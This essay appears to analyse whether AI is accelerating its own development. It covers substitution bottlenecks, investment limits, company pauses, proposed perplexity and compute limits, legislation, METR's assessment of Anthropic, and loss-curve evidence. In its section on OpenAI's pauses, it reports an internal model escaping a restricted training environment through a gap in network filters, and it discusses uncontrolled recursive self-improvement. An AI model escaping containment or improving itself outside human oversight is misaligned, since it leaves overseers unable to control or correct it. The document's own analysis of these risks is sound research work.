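The example assumes that AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks in chip research and people do the rest, AI soon does so much of its own tasks that doing more hardly helps. With an elasticity of ½, a 1 percent increase in AI labour initially raises research effort by 0.05 percent, but by only about 0.0005 percent after AI labour has grown a hundredfold. The total in the table then falls back to 0.80, and growth no longer accelerates.

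Faster automation could prevent this, as Davidson and colleagues find. In the example, AI would have to do about a third of chip research by the time its labour had grown a hundredfold, just to keep the contribution from chips at 0.25. So 5 percent may be enough to start an acceleration, but not to sustain one when tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

Economists have long made a version of this objection about the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), building on William Baumol's observation that spending shifts towards sectors where productivity grows slowly. In the usual example, American farms became vastly more productive during the twentieth century, but demand for food grew much less, so farming shrank to a small part of the economy and its further progress hardly affected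 total growth. The same could happen to every task AI masters. Growth would then depend on essential tasks that are hard to improve, such as nursing, construction or getting a permit for a power line.

Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. AI takes over 90 percent of them and does them almost for free, and the displaced workers move into the remaining 10 percent. As with the ten-day research project, output can rise at most tenfold. To grow further, the economy has to automate more tasks. If AI takes over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2 percent a year. Aghion and his coauthors show in a more general model that steady automation can produce steady growth, and the economy may have been growing this way since the Industrial Revolution.

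By the same arithmetic, output would grow by 43 percent a year if AI took over 30 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The bottleneck objection therefore also depends on the last tasks staying hard to automate for a long time. That is plausible for physical work, work the law reserves for people, and work customers want a person to do. The objection applies less to AI research, since a company can improve its software without automating nursing. But it needs electricity and chip factories for more computing power, so the wider economy holds back the investment loop more than the software loop.

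### Investing more means consuming less

Nobody can invest the same dollar that they consume. When AI systems can do all the work, the growth of the economy depends on how much people put into building more of them:

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

Suppose that each year a dollar of chips and other equipment produces a dollar of output, and a fifth of the equipment wears out. If people invest a quarter of output, the economy grows by 5 percent a year. If they invest half, it grows by 30 percent, but consumption first has to fall by a third, from 75 percent of output to 50, and voters and shareholders might refuse to accept that.

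Expecting fast growth also makes people less willing to fund it with their savings. If you expect to be much richer in ten years, an extra dollar then is worth less to you than a dollar now, so you need a high return to save. Under a standard rule dating to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, people with commonly assumed preferences want an annual return of about 2 percent plus twice the growth rate. They would finance growth of 30 percent a year only if investments returned about 62 percent a year.

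In this example, a dollar of equipment earns a dollar a year and loses 20 cents to wear, so the return is 80 percent. People also give up consumption only briefly, because it overtakes its old path in less than two years. Competition from consumption therefore can't stop the loop when returns are this high, but it could if bottlenecks lowered them, so the two objections are much stronger together. If equipment earned only 60 cents per dollar, for example, the return would be 40 percent and people would finance growth of at most 19 percent.

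In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weigh nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Their main argument for the idea is that investment can increase the number of AI workers, which it can't do for human workers. If capital and labour both double, and the larger workforce also produces better ideas, output more than doubles. They think most of the objections are unlikely to be decisive. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but don't think anyone should be highly confident of it. Their remaining uncertainties include physical bottlenecks, the pace of automation, and how strictly governments will regulate AI.

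That last uncertainty is unlike the others, since regulation depends on people's decisions about AI as well as on what AI can do.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its research twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filters. The company stopped training its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Its public products kept running. A Chinese newspaper article, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), adds that OpenAI did not rule out further pauses as its models become more capable. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company gives 1 October as the end of the second pause.

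A pause of eleven days can move later dates by about eleven days without changing the shape of the curve. Pauses that keep recurring because the models keep getting more capable do change its shape. If a two-month stop follows every doubling in a loop whose doublings would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months and so on, ten doublings take about 42 months instead of just under 24. The stops also rule out a singularity, just as a minimum length for each round does. A mandatory safety review of fixed length for each new generation would have the same effect.

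### Limits tied to measured progress

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed more systematic limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. (Pretraining loss is the same measure on another scale, and lower is better for both.) Companies would promise not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for monitoring it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

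When the proposal was made, OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026).

Anthropic's chief science officer responded within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that AI companies must not allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to happen without human oversight. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures. But he also listed drawbacks of using loss as a limit, including that it describes a model only after pretraining, the first stage of training, and so doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds.

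A limit on loss could miss much of the progress in AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit on loss would barely have restrained OpenAI in those years. Mowshowitz adds that scores depend on the training data and on how each company divides text into pieces, so they are hard to compare between companies.

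The Lucas critique applies here too. Loss may track capability well while nobody is trying to stay under a limit. Once there is a limit, companies have a reason to move their effort into stages of training that the limit doesn't cover, and loss may stop tracking capability as well. This is a good argument for using more than one measure, as Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" suggests, though someone still has to choose the other measurements.

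If such limits worked, AI capability could advance no faster than research on understanding and monitoring AI. That research might speed up too, because AI systems can help with it. A forecaster would then have to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up its own development. If AI turned out to be equally good at both, a limit might delay progress very little.

### How different limits change the curve

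Some proposals restrict the inputs to research instead of its results. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies shift computing power away from research on more capable AI. In their example, this research's share of a company's computing power falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and the company uses 51 percent to serve customers. Companies would log what their chips were doing so that auditors could check. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

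In the simple software loop, such a cut reduces C, the computing power that runs AI researchers, to 30 percent of its old level. If λ is 0.6, research proceeds at about half its former pace. With β at 0.4, the earlier example would reach infinity after about 16 years instead of 7.7. The loop would still accelerate, because the condition for acceleration depends only on λ and β. Regulators would therefore have to keep cutting computing power to hold the pace steady.

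AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that governments measure AI capabilities and adjust the required division of computing power as those capabilities change. It also suggests letting companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

A law requiring a nine-month deployment delay would rule out a singularity if companies obeyed it. But it would slow progress mostly at the start, and growth could still become extremely fast. With the values of λ and β that Li and colleagues use, software that had already improved a millionfold would improve another millionfold in about 19 months under a nine-month delay, compared with 6.4 months under a three-month delay.

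### Bills in Congress

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would go further than any of these plans. It would outlaw AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules for it. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

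Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in Reason magazine.

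Some industry leaders also want a law, though a different one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to obey such limits. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because AI has great benefits, he believes companies can build it safely, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

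### A correct model and a wrong forecast

Suppose a model predicts that AI will improve a thousandfold in the next two years if nobody interferes. Governments believe it and stop the largest training runs after one year, so the predicted improvement doesn't happen. The model may still have been right about the technology, because its prediction assumed no interference. A forecaster who left out that condition was wrong. Chalmers's "defeaters" work this way.

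A forecast of what will happen also needs a probability for the response. The estimates that Li and colleagues use imply a 74 percent chance that the returns ratio is above 1. If there were also an independent 40 percent chance that companies or governments would stop the loop early, the probability of uninterrupted acceleration would be 44 percent.

The strength of the feedback in AI progress probably affects whether people intervene. Strong feedback gives them more reason to, because it produces frightening results sooner, but it also gives them less time. OpenAI could stop a training run within days, while a bill can take years to pass and a treaty longer. Slow acceleration therefore leaves much more time for a political response than fast acceleration, provided people notice it.

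Forecasts can also cause the response to AI progress. The proposals by Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei all reflect a fear of where present progress leads. Birth rates fell without anybody needing to believe the 1960 population forecast, but a law against recursive self-improvement would depend on people expecting it to happen. Such a warning can prevent what it predicts, so a failed prediction would not show that the warning was mistaken. But a forecaster can use this defense only if somebody can identify the restraint and show that it slowed the research.

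### Why restraint is hard to keep up

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals a lead, and the lead gets larger as progress accelerates. If software becomes twice as good every four months and one company stops for two months, a rival that continues improves its software by about 41 percent. If software becomes twice as good every month, the rival's software becomes four times as good during the same pause. Faster progress therefore makes a pause set a company back further, even as the reasons to pause become stronger.

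The third version of Anthropic's safety policy reflects competitive pressure. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old version. Anthropic now states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For when AI automates research, the company does commit to pursuing the goals in a public plan, but it says the goals themselves are not hard commitments.

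Common limits are meant to let companies stop without falling behind, because all of them would stop at the same level. The limits work only if companies can check on one another, and the evidence they share for this can also inform competitors. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer idea of where the company stood.

The problem is harder between countries. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States' lead over China is far shorter than that. A slowdown in one country would then end when the other caught up. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, Lifland thinks the United States should continue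 as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China, combined with export controls on chips, but he sees the rivalry as a reason not to stop.

Rivalry also strengthens the investment loop. A company that expects its competitors to buy more chips has a reason to buy more itself, even if it would prefer that everyone bought fewer, and a government may subsidise factories for the same reason. Faster progress can therefore bring more investment and more restraint at the same time. Lasting restraint requires every company and country near the frontier to agree, whereas one willing investor is enough for more money to flow in.

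## What measurements from 2026 show about the feedback

If AI is already changing its own rate of improvement, AI systems should be improving faster than before, and their help to researchers should be the cause. If the feedback is strong enough for an intelligence explosion, the pace should also keep rising as that help improves. Outsiders could check very little of this until 2026, when an independent group studied one company's internal records and two companies published their loss curves. The evidence that progress has sped up is fairly good. The evidence that AI's help caused the speedup is weaker, and the data cover too short a time to show whether the pace is still rising.

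### How much of Anthropic's work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. In May, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

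These figures measure individual steps in the research, and speeding those up speeds up the research as a whole only until other steps limit it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Another reason for caution is that, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

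Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, offers a better definition of a speed-up in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. AI speeds up a company's researchers fourfold if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and having employees who do four hours of work in every hour without it, meetings and thinking included. In April 2026 Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. By July Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, was arguing that eight times as much code plausibly meant a speed-up of more than twofold. In October, Anthropic's own staff put the speed-up at about twelvefold on average, but these were informal polls, answered with emoji reactions to a message.

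### Eleven weeks inside the company

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team did not try out the unreleased models itself.

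The main public measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic computes its own version, called AECI. METR compared how fast these scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they now rise 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years.

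*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the true uncertainty is larger than that interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

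Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Their judgement rests partly on evidence that isn't public.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest. But METR attributes most of the acceleration that remained by October 2026 to AI, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the pace rose only 1.4 times, the lower estimate, the same share makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

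METR acknowledges that the 80 percent is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. AI was still mainly helping people with their research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck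 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be one of the most important findings for anyone forecasting an intelligence explosion, but it is one of the hardest to check because the details of bottlenecks are redacted.

Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning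 threshold.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The technology writer Ramez Naam questioned Anthropic's benchmark scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the large jump in capability with Mythos Preview, raises the concern that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, making its scores higher than Epoch AI's independent ones. Naam therefore rescaled Mythos Preview's score to make it comparable with public results.

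Such inflation exaggerates the acceleration only if it affects the newest models more than earlier ones, because adding the same number of points to every Anthropic score leaves the rate of improvement unchanged. AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, compared with roughly 15 before. If the latest scores are five points too high relative to those of a year earlier, the real gain is about 24 points, and progress is about 1.6 times as fast as before instead of 1.9. Inflation would have to reach about 14 points within a year to explain the whole acceleration. Naam's objection is therefore a good reason to trust the size of the estimate less, but a weaker reason to think that progress hasn't accelerated at all.

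Mythos Preview may also have been an unusually large model for its time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it belonged to a new tier above the company's Opus models, and that progress could slow again once computing power returned to its trend. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this explaining the whole year's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that if the chart showed only public models, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out.

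But they do not rule out a one-time jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, matched the data quite well. If that is right, progress still accelerated somewhat, but forecasters who extend the steeper line would be treating part of the jump as a trend.

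Another objection accepts the acceleration but attributes it to a different cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of 90 percent in the best ECI score, to April 2024, around the time that companies began training models to reason at length. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration happened at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about a factor of two. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic might have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

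This explanation fits the public data well and agrees with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR still attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, after seeing internal data that nostalgebraist had not seen. Anthropic redacted the main evidence for that judgement, so readers cannot fully check it.

The acceleration may also be narrower than a single index suggests. Epoch AI looked for the earlier acceleration in four measures and found no sign of it in one, which was built from a test called WeirdML. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Progress can speed up on the kinds of task that companies train for and stay steady elsewhere. This matters for the feedback loop because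 choosing which experiment to run is much harder to score than a coding task.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Researchers would have to become much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

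She starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Let s be the old growth rate of software efficiency and h that of training compute, so that effective compute grew at s + h. If the total now grows twice as fast while h is unchanged, software has to grow m times as fast as before:

ms + h = 2(s + h), so m = 2 + h/s

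If training compute had been growing half as fast as software, m is 2.5, and if equally fast, 3. Cotra's estimate is also about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step assumes that a point on the capability index represents the same proportional gain in effective compute before and after the acceleration. If reinforcement learning now raises scores by a point with a smaller gain in effective compute, software may have sped up less than this.

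Cotra next estimates how much faster researchers would have to work. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 1. If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

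Squaring makes the result very sensitive to the measurement. The table assumes that software and training compute had been growing equally fast and that AI caused all of the acceleration. The last column gives computing power a weight of two thirds, which is roughly its share of research spending at AI companies.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of software progress | Labour needed with equal weights | Labour needed if computing power has a weight of two thirds |
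|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 times | 22 times |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 times | 111 times |

METR's range of benchmark estimates is therefore compatible with researchers being hardly faster than before or more than twenty times as fast.

The labour required also depends on σ. With equal weights, tripling the pace of software progress takes 26 times the labour if σ is 0.7. If σ is ½, extra labour can at most double research effort, so no amount of it would reach Cotra's central range. So if her reading of METR's result is right, the result is some evidence against the strictest form of the computing bottleneck. It isn't conclusive, because better software may also have reduced the computing each experiment needs, in which case the number of experiments rose above its earlier trend.

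Cotra then raises her estimate to perhaps 10, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas faster. Suppose software efficiency used to double every year, which required research effort to double every year, and efficiency now doubles every six months. At first, with equal weights, researchers need to be 4 times as fast as they would be without AI. They need to be 8 times as fast after six months, when they are working on problems they would otherwise have reached half a year later, and 16 times as fast after a year. These numbers assume a returns ratio of 1, and the requirement would grow more slowly with a higher ratio.

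If ideas get harder to find and AI's help stayed at today's level, progress would gradually slow from its doubled pace towards its old rate. A forecaster who expects the doubled pace to continue is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that AI will keep helping more.

Cotra notes that her 10 is close to the 12 from the polls at Anthropic, but I would not treat the match as confirmation. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and the calculation gives 6 or 22 with other reasonable weights. Poll respondents may also be reporting their speed on the tasks they do now, including some they would never have attempted without AI.

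The last step is for the acceleration to compound. If it does, Cotra concludes that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Compounding requires at least a high enough returns ratio, experiments that don't become the bottleneck, and rounds of development short enough to fit several into a year. METR's measurement doesn't test any of these directly. Comparing the average rates before and after October 2025 can show that progress got faster, but not that it is still getting faster.

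### Two loss curves

The capability index is also weakened by the fact that models eventually get nearly everything right on its benchmarks. Pretraining loss doesn't have this problem. OpenAI's published data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. At these rates, loss fell more in six months of 2026 than in the three years before.

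The factor of seven depends on how the trend is fitted, and other fits give about four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is also small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

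Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, also seems to fall faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index, MCI, shows a break in early 2026, though one would expect a break there too if AI had suddenly become much better at speeding up research. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, while loss reflects only the first.

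*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length. If OpenAI's progress came mostly from such training until 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, total capability could rise steadily while loss suddenly fell faster. METR describes this as a possible explanation in unfinished research. If it is right, the break in loss mainly reflects a change in the source of progress and is much weaker evidence about the overall pace.

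### Two years of research arriving at once

The break in OpenAI's curve may have an explanation that doesn't involve AI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break matches what people outside the company already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that the next large model followed five or six months later, which leaves enough time for a training run of three or four months.

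On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied ideas developed in the meantime, and used computing power it had accumulated but not yet put into a large run. These changes would normally have been spread over years, but they came within months of each other. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found.

That seems right for the sudden break in February. Solving a technical problem can put a kink in the loss curve, while a gradual speedup from AI would more naturally bend it. It is less clear for the months since. AI may have helped OpenAI find its mistakes or carry out the backlog of ideas, and we can't separate that help from people's work by looking at the loss curve.

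The delay also makes the earlier years look too slow. Averaging the nine months at the new rate with the two slow years before them gives a fall of about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the old rate but well under half the new one. If gw is right, the rate in the coming years should be closer to this average than to the 2026 rate.

### What each explanation predicts for 2027

The faster progress of the past year could be a one-time jump, a lasting increase in pace, or the start of a compounding acceleration. The table gives rough predictions for each, based on the present AECI rate of 29 points a year and the earlier rate of about 15. In the compounding case, the assumed pace rises smoothly and doubles over the year, a much milder acceleration than in Cotra's naive extrapolation.

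| | AECI gain after six months | AECI gain after a year | Fall in OpenAI's loss over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 7.6 | 15 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Steady faster pace | 14.5 | 29 | 0.16 |
| Compounding acceleration | 17.3 | 42 | 0.23 |

A one-time jump should become visible fairly soon, because progress would slow to half its present pace. It is much harder to tell a steady pace from a compounding one, because after six months they differ by less than three points, while Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score alone is about seven points wide. After a year the difference is 13 points, but by then, in the compounding case, AI would be improving twice as fast as at the start.

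The companies would see the difference earlier than outsiders, because they have more models to compare and know when their own staff got each one. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay before a new model affects research, so some of the effect of late-2026 models may not appear until well into 2027.

A steady faster pace in 2027 would have a different explanation depending on what caused Anthropic's acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right that it came from reinforcement learning, the pace would need no feedback from AI. If Cotra is right that it came from AI, the feedback would have kept growing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A forecaster could not tell these explanations apart from benchmark scores alone, and would need to know how much research the company gets done with and without its AI, for instance from experiments in which some teams work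 with an older model.

Whichever explanation is right, the past year's trend already includes AI's help at its recent level, so only help beyond that level can justify forecasting progress faster than that trend.

### How two earlier forecasts did

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a dynamic forecast that included the feedback from the start. In the scenario, AI assistants make a leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027, and the acceleration continues until machines far surpass people. One can compare the forecast's early stages with what happened.

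At first, METR's time horizon grew more slowly than the scenario predicted. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. According to *tdko's shortform*, GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability when it came out in August 2025. The scenario's super-exponential line reached four hours by the end of that year, almost ten times as long. tdko took the result as strong evidence against the super-exponential model.

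By November 2026 Mowshowitz judged that progress was several months ahead of the scenario, based on the speed-up of research rather than the length of tasks. Cotra's estimate that software progress was 2 to 3 times as fast in October 2026 is close to the scenario's figure for the following January. Progress can be ahead of the scenario on research speed-up and behind it on task length. This would mean that AI systems sped up research more than systems that can handle tasks of the same length do in the scenario. His comparison also depends entirely on estimates for one company, with all the uncertainty in METR's range.

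The simplest alternative to *AI 2027* is to extend METR's task-length trend without any feedback. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* shows them growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, which means doubling every 3.6 months. The simple extension was therefore also too slow, although the doubling time shortened too early for AI-assisted research to be the likely reason.

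Two static forecasts for December 2027 differ by a factor of thirteen because they assume different growth rates. GPT-5's time horizon at 50 percent reliability was 2 hours and 17 minutes. From there, doubling every seven months gives 37 hours by December 2027, or about one working week. Growing tenfold each year gives about 490 hours, or twelve working weeks.

Statistical problems account for little of that difference. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

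A more serious problem is that equal ratios of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passing through this easy range would have seemed to improve very fast, which could explain part of the acceleration in 2024. It can't explain the rapid growth since GPT-5, which was already past that range.

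*METR Time Horizons* expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies spent a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that share quickly. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues similarly that the catch-up in such training might be a one-time gain that moves the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Both forecasts account for a limit that a straight-line extrapolation ignores. METR's results from Anthropic show no slowdown by October 2026, so if the limit is real, either it had not yet taken effect or something else had made up for it.

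It is getting harder to measure the feedback using task lengths, because few of METR's tasks take more than a working day. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research differ widely. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research AI does. He projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. In February 2026, Kwa's simple model at METR predicted 99 percent automation in about 2032. The model predates most of the 2026 evidence of acceleration, so its date may be too late. But Todd's extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to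 automate as the recent ones, and neither METR's assessment nor the loss curves measure how hard those tasks are.
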